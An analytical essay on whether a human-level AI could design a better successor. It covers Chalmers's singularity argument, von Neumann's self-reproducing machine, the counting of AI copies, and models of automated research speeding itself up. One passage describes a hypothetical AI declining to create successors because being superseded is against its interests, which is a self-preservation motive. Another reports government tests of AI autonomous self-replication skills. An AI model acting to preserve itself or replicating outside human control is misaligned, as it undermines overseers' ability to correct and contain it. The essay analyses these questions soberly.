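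A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If people turned out not to be clever enough to build AI+, for example, premise 2 would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

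Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it in detail, and that the emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument on the grounds that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. Any creature that asks how often intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did, so its evolution on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems about how easy it is to produce. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that such worries made the argument from evolution secondary, and he relied mainly on emulation.

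Premise 2 covers the distance that matters here, from a machine that matches the average person to one that beats the cleverest. Chalmers supports it in three steps:

- If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
- If so, "we will have the capacity to extend the method" soon afterwards.
- Extending the method will yield AI+.

A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, although genetic engineering might one day change that. Brain emulation may not be either, because refining an emulation makes it a more faithful copy of the original brain without making it more intelligent than that brain.

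Emulation could also help if engineers ran emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters, modified them to make them more intelligent, or learned enough from them about cognition to build something else. Chalmers thinks each of these approaches needs some other method to supplement the copying. This creates some tension in his argument, because he trusts emulation most to deliver AI but doubts that it can be extended. He answers that emulation would greatly speed up the search for a method that can be extended.

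He is more confident about the alternatives. Almost every program ever written has turned out to be improvable, so AI that people programmed directly should be too. If AI came from machine learning, people could improve the learning algorithm and extend the training, and if it came from artificial evolution, they could improve and extend the evolutionary process.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the definition of an extendible method, though Chalmers says that both it and the second step follow immediately. By his definition, a method is extendible if it produces a system of level 100 and people can easily improve it until it produces one of level 110. But AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent human, who is far above level 110. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained that no method is extendible without limit, and Chalmers answered that a small, finite amount of extension is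 enough. But if AI begins exactly at the human average, that amount has to cover the whole upper half of the human range.

This also affects Chalmers's reply to sceptics, who might hold that humans are near the peak of possible intelligence, or that the human capacity to create intelligence reaches its limit "at just the point of creating human-level intelligence". He finds both ideas implausible, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit fell at one exact point. But a limit anywhere between the average person and the cleverest one would be enough to block premise 2, so the coincidence is less remarkable than he suggests.

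Premise 3 is a more careful version of Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. The difference in intelligence between the two sets the minimum step, and each later system must exceed its own creator by at least that much. For instance, if people of level 140 built a system of level 154, the next system would have to reach 168. According to the premise, these steps will continue unless defeaters prevent them. The successor condition requires only one step, so whether the steps would continue is a question for the theory of intelligence explosions.

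### Who takes the first step

In premise 2 of the extension argument, "we" refers to people. People build the average machine and improve the method until it produces a machine cleverer than any of them. The premise does not require the average machine to design anything. Machines take over the designing only in premise 3, when they are already better at it than humans.

Good divided the labour in the same way. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of "ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though he gave no reason for that figure. In his account,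 people would spend the money, and the ordinary machine wouldn't contribute to its replacement. Vinge, too, expected that "people" who could build a human-level machine would soon build a better one.

If the method is extendible, Chalmers's argument answers well enough the question of whether superintelligence is coming. But it doesn't show that a human-level machine would meet the threshold definition, which requires that the machine itself can produce a more advanced one. The argument shows only that a more advanced one will probably follow it. Suppose that designers of level 140 build a system of level 100, then one of level 120 and then one of level 150. Good's reasoning guarantees a better successor only from the system of level 150. The first two match or exceed the average human but may be unable to build anything better than themselves.

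The date of the singularity then depends on when a machine can build a better successor. Human-level AI would come earlier, and on Chalmers's timetable it could come decades earlier. An announcement that AI has matched the average human would not by itself be evidence that the definition has been met. Someone would have to test the machine's ability to design AI.

### Counting generations

The distinction between what people build and what machines build is easy to lose, and Rosenbloom has a notation that keeps track of it. By a "being" he means a system that can sense and act. He calls a being artificial if a natural being created it (giving birth doesn't count), and an exponent records how many acts of creation separate it from nature:

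- An artificial⁰ being is natural, like a human.
- An artificial¹ being, or simply an artificial one, is the creation of a natural being.
- An artificial² being is the creation of an artificial being.
- In general, an artificialⁿ being is the creation of an artificialⁿ⁻¹ being.

The successor may be a new being with a different architecture, or it may be the creator after it has modified its own architecture. Good considered the second possibility when he mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

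Rosenbloom then says that the intelligence singularity occurs when all of the following hold:

- An artificialⁿ being, with n greater than 0, attains superhuman intelligence.
- It creates further degrees of artificialness, each of which provides a better approximation to intelligence.
- The improvement, measured as a percentage, does not decrease from one degree to the next.

Gains of 10%, 10% and 12% would satisfy the last condition, but gains of 10% and 8% would not. The condition is meant to produce exponential growth.

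In this definition, "approximation" refers to how close an actual mind comes to one of three ideal levels of intelligence that Rosenbloom describes. Immediate intelligence is choosing the best action here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. Full-spectrum intelligence adds much of the rest of what humans have, including language, self-awareness, feelings and social life. Intelligence is superhuman if it approximates any one of these levels better than humans do, so a machine could be superhuman at immediate intelligence and still lack feelings.

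In this notation, both the AI and the AI+ of Chalmers's second premise are artificial¹, because people made them. The AI+ may be far more intelligent, but it belongs to the same generation. A being is artificial² only if a machine created it. The successor condition is therefore that an artificial¹ being that matches the average human can create a better artificial² being. Rosenbloom requires the first being to be superhuman and the gains to continue after it creates a successor. He also requires it to actually create that successor, whereas the threshold definition requires only that it could.

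Rosenbloom doubts that his own definition can be satisfied for long, because an approximation can't be better than the ideal it approximates. If humans were 60% of the way to one of the ideals, successive gains of 10% would take the machines to 66%, then to about 73%, 80%, 88% and 97%, and a sixth would exceed 100%. He gives no such figures, but questions whether there is enough headroom above human level for more than a small number of degrees. His doubt counts against exponential growth, though the threshold definition needs only one degree of headroom.

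The notation works best when each system has a single kind of creator, but real projects rarely have just one. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working in very close partnership. In chess, for example, the machine would do routine calculations quickly and accurately, and the human would supply imagination. If researchers and a human-level AI design the next system together, it is partly artificial¹ and partly artificial². Rosenbloom allows for this by dropping the exponent when the degree is unclear or mixed.

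A checkable definition has to specify how much of the work the machine must do itself. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so counting any contribution from the machine would make the condition far too easy to meet. Requiring it to mine its own silicon would be too strict, since no human engineer would meet that condition either. It seems reasonable to let people supply the hardware, electricity and money, and to ask whether the machine can make the design decisions that produce the improvement.

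### Whether a cleverer machine is a better designer

Walsh considers one of the strongest objections to the idea that a human-level machine could build a better one to be that it confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at the task. He quotes Chalmers as saying that if a learning algorithm produces AI, people will probably soon be able to improve it. Walsh asks why that should be likely, since progress in such algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy. Learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a particular task, and no amount of tuning seems to raise it.

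As evidence, Walsh points to deep learning, the technique behind the AI advances of the 2010s. It had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. People had made every improvement to the deep learning algorithms. Walsh sees the same pattern in humans, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

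Some of this evidence favours Chalmers. Walsh says that the gains in deep learning came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks. These changes extend the learning process, which is one of the two things Chalmers said people would be able to do, and they worked without a new algorithm. The objection is therefore a weak criticism of the extension premise.

Walsh's criticism is much stronger against the successor condition, which requires the machine itself to do the improving. A speech recogniser can't improve deep learning because it can't design algorithms. Good's ultraintelligent machine can do so by definition, but a human-level machine may not be able to. Walsh's example is less convincing than it was in 2016, now that even sceptics such as Riemer and Peter say that AI writes code better than nearly everyone. But designing AI also requires finding ideas worth coding.

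Walsh goes further and argues that even a superhuman machine may not be able to start a singularity. This argument fails against Good, because a machine that couldn't design better machines than people do wouldn't be ultraintelligent. It has some force against Chalmers, whose AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human on some overall measure. A machine could meet that standard with a brilliant memory and perfect logic while being a mediocre engineer. Chalmers himself lists this among the ways the proportionality thesis could fail: "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers".

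Chalmers's remedy is to replace intelligence in the argument with a specific capacity, which he calls G. Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x can create. The capacity is self-amplifying, starting from x, if G′(x) is greater than G(x) and if G′ keeps rising at least in proportion to G in the systems that follow. His example is programming ability. His premise is that some capacity is self-amplifying starting from humans.

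The successor condition is G′(x) > G(x), where x is the human-level machine. In the earlier example, the designers have G = 140 and G′ = 100, so the condition fails even for them. It fails for anyone who has built a human-level machine but nothing as capable as themselves, and the extension premise amounts to a prediction that the condition will soon hold for them.

A drawback of this remedy is that if the capacity that grows is programming ability, the successor may be no better at anything else. Chalmers treats this as a separate obstacle, because people care about a singularity only if growth in that capacity also improves others, such as the ability to do science. He suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make an explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question. The threshold definition doesn't specify how the successor must be "more advanced".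 The natural reading is that it should be better in the same range of abilities that established parity, or at least better in some and worse in none.

A good designer that improves a system by small changes could also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better. Chalmers replies that such dead ends should be uncommon because there are so many ways to vary an intelligent system, and that designers can also switch directly to a promising design that is quite different. His reply is plausible for systems with an enormous number of adjustable parts, but he offers no evidence about how often such switches succeed.

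Two of Chalmers's critics argued that no machine could make the step. Igor Aleksander, an engineer, held that designing something more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution need neither, since they can reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. Good had similarly thought in 1965 that the designers of an artificial neural network wouldn't need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network could learn meanings from reward and correction, much as a child does.

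Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, used the theory of computation to argue that an ordinary machine cannot create a superintelligent one. An ordinary machine can compute only what a Turing machine can, and it cannot create a machine that computes more than that, which he took superintelligence to require. Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously among systems of the same computational class. If human brains are in the ordinary class, then so are the brains of mice and of Einstein, and there is no reason to think that Einstein had the highest intelligence possible in that class.

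A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley challenged Good's argument with another of the same form. A superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes that conclusion. Chalmers objected that people may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, because brains have limits that no teacher can change.

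AI designers have an advantage here, since they can change a system's capacity as well as what it learns. But the parody shows that Good's form of argument establishes nothing until someone shows that the first super-designer can exist and that its design ability passes on to what it designs. For machines, these are factual questions, and pointing out that design is an intellectual activity doesn't answer either of them.

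### A machine that could but doesn't

A machine might be able to build a better one but never do it. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Humans might decide against building AI+, or prevent others from building it. An AI+ might not want to create successors, either because people designed it that way or because it was intelligent enough to see that being superseded was against its interests. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater, but he doesn't think it very likely.

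None of this stops a machine from meeting the threshold definition, which depends on what it *can* produce, but it does make the definition harder to check. Building a better machine proves the capacity, but a machine that hasn't built one may be unable, unwilling or without an opportunity. Chalmers proposes that having a capacity means that you would succeed if you were sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. He concedes that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking favourable circumstances is blurred, and that a shortage of resources can count as either.

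Resources are likely to be the hard case in practice, because training an advanced AI system takes a great deal of computing power. A human-level machine might write a complete and correct design for its successor but be unable to build it. Under the proposal above, it would still have the capacity to do so if "reasonably favourable" conditions include access to the necessary computers. Someone would have to pay to build the successor, however, because there would be no other way to find out whether the design was any good.

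## Copying a system and building a better one

Some wordings of the successor condition use the phrase "build or replicate", so that a machine qualifies if it can replicate a more advanced intelligence. "Replicate" could mean any of three abilities:

- Copying itself: the machine makes another machine of the same kind.
- Reproducing a better design: the machine makes a more advanced system from plans that already exist.
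- Designing something better: the machine works out the plans for a more advanced system.

Only the ability to design something better clearly satisfies the successor condition. A machine that can only copy itself fails, however many copies it makes, because a perfect copy is exactly as capable as the original. A machine that reproduces an existing, better design succeeds only if the condition is read literally. On that reading, an office computer also produces a more advanced system when somebody uses it to copy the files of a leading AI model, even though copying takes the same ability whatever the files contain.

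A harder case is an AI system that trains its own successor by following engineers' instructions. The condition depends on who makes the design decisions, so the system meets it only if the instructions leave important decisions to the system.

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues give three conditions for a singularity: somebody achieves AGI, it replicates, and it becomes visible to the world. Copying is enough to meet the second condition, which they consider assured because John von Neumann showed in 1948 how a machine could copy itself. They also expect an AGI to improve itself in a loop, but that improvement doesn't come from the copying process.

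### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann hoped to produce machines complex enough to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that he regarded mere self-replication as trivial, since even crystals do it. He therefore required that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on changes to its offspring.

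His first version was a thought experiment. A machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders and switches, which it can catch and join together. It has three units and a tape:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts. It uses up the description as it works.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
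- The controller, C, switches the other two units on in the right order and releases the finished product.
- The tape holds the description, in a binary code made from the same kinds of parts as everything else.

The constructor resembles Alan Turing's universal computing machine, which can carry out any computation when given a suitable description of that computation. According to *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, von Neumann took the hint for the constructor from Turing's machine.

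Let T(X) stand for a tape that describes the machine X. To make the machine A + B + C reproduce, give it the tape T(A + B + C):

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one tape into two.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one of the tapes, builds a new A + B + C and destroys that tape in the process.
3. The controller attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and sets it free.

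The new machine now has everything the original started with. The original has lost its tape and can't reproduce again, but making three copies in step 1 instead of two would fix that.

Von Neumann's design works because the constructor reads the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the constructor had to build the tape too, the description would need to include a description of itself, which would need to include another, and so on forever. A constructor without a copier would produce only one generation because, as *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) notes, its offspring would have no code. Living cells also read and copy their DNA, but von Neumann proposed his scheme five years before Watson and Crick published its structure.

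Von Neumann later moved the machine to a grid of squares, each in one of a small number of states. One machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first computer implementation, a simplified one, to 1995.

### Making something more complicated

The machine was meant to resolve a conflict between the seemingly obvious idea that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last and the fact that living things have had descendants far more complicated than themselves. Machines should get simpler because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as the means to build it.

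Von Neumann answered that a machine with more than a certain number of parts can make machines as complicated as itself or more so, while a machine with fewer parts can make only simpler ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his remark that above this threshold the process, if properly arranged, "can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate.

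His design shows how the increase could happen. Suppose somebody adds the plans for any extra device D, such as a calculator, to the tape. The machine A + B + C, given the tape T(A + B + C + D), builds A + B + C + D and attaches a copy of the same tape. The offspring has a calculator, which its parent lacked, and will pass it on. But the plans for the calculator were already on the tape, so the parent only reproduced a better design.

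Random errors could also change the plans. An error in the tape's description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. An error in the description of D gives the offspring a different device, D′, which later generations inherit. Most of these changes would be useless or harmful, but selection could preserve the few improvements. A better design would then appear without any machine having worked it out, as eyes evolved without a designer.

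Neither route requires the machine to be intelligent. Von Neumann's argument therefore removes one objection to the successor condition, that a machine could never make anything more advanced than itself. But it doesn't show that a machine, even one above the threshold, can find a better design.

Complexity is also not the same as intelligence. A machine could gain a million parts without gaining any new abilities. Von Neumann therefore tried to define what he called "complication" by what a machine can do, but he conceded that the concept was vague. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) quotes the question behind his work, whether machines that build machines can progress "from simpler types to increasingly complicated types". The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin reads this as a question about open-ended evolution, which is evolution that keeps producing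 new complexity. Open-ended evolution seems to describe von Neumann's subject better than machine intelligence does.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a similar threshold may govern language models that improve themselves. No single number measures a language model's complexity, so they define the threshold as the ability to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever the system is improving. They judge that current models fall short.

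They offer this as an analogy and a hypothesis, and it may be right about systems that rewrite themselves. It is less relevant to the successor condition. A machine could meet that condition by designing a system quite unlike itself, much as people have built AI without a complete description of their own brains.

### Why copying matters more for software

Zhang and colleagues also observe that copying a computer file is not self-reproduction, because the operating system does the copying. Unlike von Neumann's machine, a language model doesn't contain its own copier. For most practical purposes, however, the number of copies matters more than what makes them.

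Organisms are slow to copy because they pass on very little of what they have learned. The child of two engineers knows no engineering at birth and needs about two decades of growth and education to become a useful engineer. A copy of a trained AI model includes everything the model learned in training and is as capable as the original as soon as it runs. The developer pays for the training once, and each extra copy needs only a computer to run on.

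The supply of computers can also grow much faster than the supply of people. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI adds that copies doing different jobs could share what they learn. This would be a large advantage over people, who have to teach one another, but models with fixed parameters would first need retraining or a shared store of notes.

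Whether an AI system could make and run copies of itself without human help is a separate question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes controlled tests of some of the skills this would require. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, gives the figures as under 5% and more than 60% in its news summary, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

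The tasks were simplified, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It cautions that its tests don't capture everything that would matter in the real world, and according to BABL AI, it considered autonomous replication there unlikely at the time. Success on separate skills can exaggerate the chance of success at the whole job. A system with an independent 60% chance at each of five consecutive steps would finish only about 8% of the time. But the tests covered models released up to October 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since.

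The UK AI Security Institute tests AI research and development separately from self-replication, and the threshold definition should separate them too. A system could excel at copying itself but be unable to improve on its own design, while one that excels at design might have no access to the computers needed to run a copy.

### What many copies could do together

A developer can run as many copies of a system as its computers allow, even if the system could not arrange this itself. Together, the copies might design a successor that one copy could not, just as a team of engineers can build an aircraft that none of them could build alone.

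*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computers could support a team the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers. Leading companies currently employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The calculation uses tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI's computing power for running models can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat that many tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a working day that takes about ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range of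 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. If the first expert-level systems cost a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for its customers.

Epoch AI, whose method Chan and colleagues follow, reached a lower figure in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million, and called the calculation speculative. The figure covers only tasks that AI can already do. Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work:

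| Basis for comparing AI with a person | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day | 80 million |
| Tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of software tasks | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Rough computing power of a human brain | 100,000 |

Even the lowest of these is about ten times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. The number of copies is very uncertain, but a shortage of them seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

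These totals don't distinguish between the number of researchers and their speed. The same 10¹³ tokens could come from 20 million researchers working at human pace or from 2 million working ten times as fast. The faster group would be more useful for research in which each step depends on the result of the last.

A common objection is that more workers duplicate one another's efforts. Chan and colleagues accept this, and add that some of the most valuable research may be hard to divide among many workers. Copies of one model may be especially prone to duplicating work, because they had the same training and are likely to have similar ideas and the same blind spots.

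Suppose that 1,000 experiments are worth trying and that each copy picks one at random. A thousand copies would try only about 632 different experiments. Ten thousand copies would almost certainly cover them all, but at least 9,000 of their runs would be repeats. Coordinating the copies so that each runs a different experiment would prevent most of this waste, but 20 million copies would still have only 1,000 experiments worth trying.

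Ability is a more serious problem for the threshold definition. Chan and colleagues say that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But a machine that only just meets the parity condition matches the average human, who can't do AI research at all, so their estimate, which is about researchers, doesn't apply to it. If one copy can't program, twenty million copies can't either, unless they can learn.

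Copies would help most if the machine's abilities were uneven and it was already a competent AI researcher. The copies could then work on different parts of the design and check one another's results. A system slightly too weak to design a better one alone might manage it with copies of itself.

It seems fair to count such a group of copies towards the successor condition, since nobody expects one human engineer to build an advanced AI system alone. But a tester would have to state how many copies were running and on what hardware. Otherwise the same system could pass or fail depending on how much hardware a company could afford.

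## Whether one better successor starts a runaway process

A machine meets the successor condition if it can build one system better than itself, but most accounts of the singularity involve a chain of successors that keeps improving, usually at an accelerating pace.

Suppose a machine at level 100 builds one at 110, which builds one at 115, which builds one at 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine in the chain meets the successor condition, but none reaches 120, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to only 20. If every machine is instead 10% better than its maker, the levels rise without limit and pass 11,000 within fifty generations.

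Machines can also improve without limit even when each gain is smaller than the last. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the machines eventually pass any level, but they would need more than 12,000 generations to reach 200.

The time each generation takes matters as much as the gain. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses as a toy model. If AI systems doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In this model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4.

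Combining these gains and times gives very different outcomes for a machine that starts at level 100:

| Gain in each generation | Every generation takes two years | Each generation takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain, starting at 10 | Approaches 120 | Approaches 120 within four years |
| Always 10 points | Rises by 5 points a year | Passes every level within four years |
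| Always 10% | Grows by about 5% a year | Passes every level within four years |

Ord proves that a chain like this reaches infinity at a definite date only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. All six chains in the table meet the successor condition, but only two produce a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### Weak and strong singularities

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The threshold definition is close to the weak form, but it requires only equality with the average human and adds one step of improvement.

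His model has two stages. While people design AI, its level A grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on human intelligence I:

dA/dt = kIA

When A reaches I, AI replaces people as the engineer, so A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = kA²

The solution to this second equation goes to infinity at a definite date. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that the human brain was 100 times as powerful as the machines of 2019. On these assumptions, machines catch up after ten years, and the solution goes to infinity about two years later, around 2030. He regards this date as a lower bound, partly because a machine with the brain's computing power would not necessarily have its intelligence.

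Each extra factor of ten in the human lead delays the date by only five years. The date depends much more on how AI improves once it has taken over. If its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence (dA/dt = kA ln A), A grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date. Random setbacks can also postpone the explosion. In one set of simulations, the version without randomness exploded after 25 periods, while versions with it did so after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, or not within the 200 simulated.

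Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because anything that reaches infinity must have passed every lower threshold on the way. This holds for thresholds on the same scale, but infinite intelligence would not guarantee that humans understood or controlled the process. He also accepts that real machines can't reach infinity, and treats infinity as a sign that some abrupt change is coming. But a definition that people should be able to check has to describe something that can happen.

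### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

Solomonoff's machines get faster, which doesn't necessarily make them more intelligent. Hutter separates a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond human level. He imagines a virtual world full of software people. If its owners run it a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no change inside it, because their surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. The outside world seems to them to slow down, but the people out there don't seem any less intelligent.

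If a software agent speeds up but its environment does not, the agent has more time to think before each action and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information, however long they think.

A machine could easily produce a faster version of itself. If speed alone counted as progress, moving the same program to a better computer would satisfy the successor condition. A reasonable rule is that the successor must solve problems that its maker could not solve even with more time.

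Intelligence might also have a maximum. Hutter points out that in a world containing only tic-tac-toe, nothing could be more intelligent than a perfect player, and perfect play is easy to learn. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer could feasibly calculate it. Suppose that perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and that a chess program's intelligence at time t is t. Its intelligence rises steadily toward 1 as t approaches 1. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − t) instead, the same program's intelligence goes to infinity over the same period.

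Ord makes a similar point about reliability. A system's average running time before a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, but its accuracy has only reached 100%. Neither example shows that people are near the top of the range, and Hutter doubts that we are.

### How automated research could speed itself up

For Chan and colleagues, compressing years of AI progress into months or less is enough to count as an intelligence explosion, even if nothing becomes infinite. They focus on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

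The proposed mechanism has two parts. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more and better researchers. This larger workforce then produces still better AI systems, which expand the workforce again. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but AI could do a much larger share of the work, and it already does a large share of the coding.

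Whether the loop speeds up depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Chan and colleagues start from a standard model in economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises if λ is greater than β, and r is simply λ/β:

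- If r is above 1, each improvement brings in enough extra research to make the next one come faster.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same percentage rate.
- If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls as ideas get harder to find.

In the model's last case, A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Every generation could therefore build a better successor without an explosion ever taking place.

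*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r using historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which favours acceleration, but the 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take about 17 months:

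4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. This calculation rests on assumptions and starts only after AI has taken over all the research. If the same shortening continued forever, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down in that limit, because some problems must be solved in order and hardware speed is limited.

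The input value of 1.40 for λ looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In the version of the model that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts. r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how fast. If λ is 1 and β is low enough to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

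### Four sources of friction

Diminishing returns are the first of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss, and r is meant to measure them. They think the evidence favours an explosion but is limited. The estimates of r come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from computing power, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. The labour figures are also crude, since Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the whole debate as shakier than most people realise.

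The second friction is the supply of computing power and data. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and even an unlimited number of researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same machines. The calculation above ignores this limit. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* identifies the same gap in the model, which reaches a singularity by assuming that thinking alone drives progress.

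The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a common economic formula for combining labour L with computing power K. With equal weight on the two, progress is proportional to

(½L^−0.2 + ½K^−0.2)^−5

If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, progress can speed up by at most a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A workforce a thousand times as large, roughly the difference between thousands of human researchers and millions of AI ones, would still speed progress up about tenfold. But a modest change in the exponent −0.2 would change these results considerably, and nobody knows its true value for AI research.

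Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which is unclear. If they must, the available data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better.

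According to an automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. That would be enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. The correction relies on a particular formula for combining labour and computers, so it casts doubt on the estimates of r without refuting them.

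Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that work. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a system can test a change and see whether it helps. Biology suits it less, because the tests often involve slow and expensive physical experiments. The loop might therefore produce systems that are very good at improving algorithms but only slightly better at anything else.

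The third friction is tasks that are hard to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, one step after another, even infinitely fast AI could make the process only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation can overcome this limit if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

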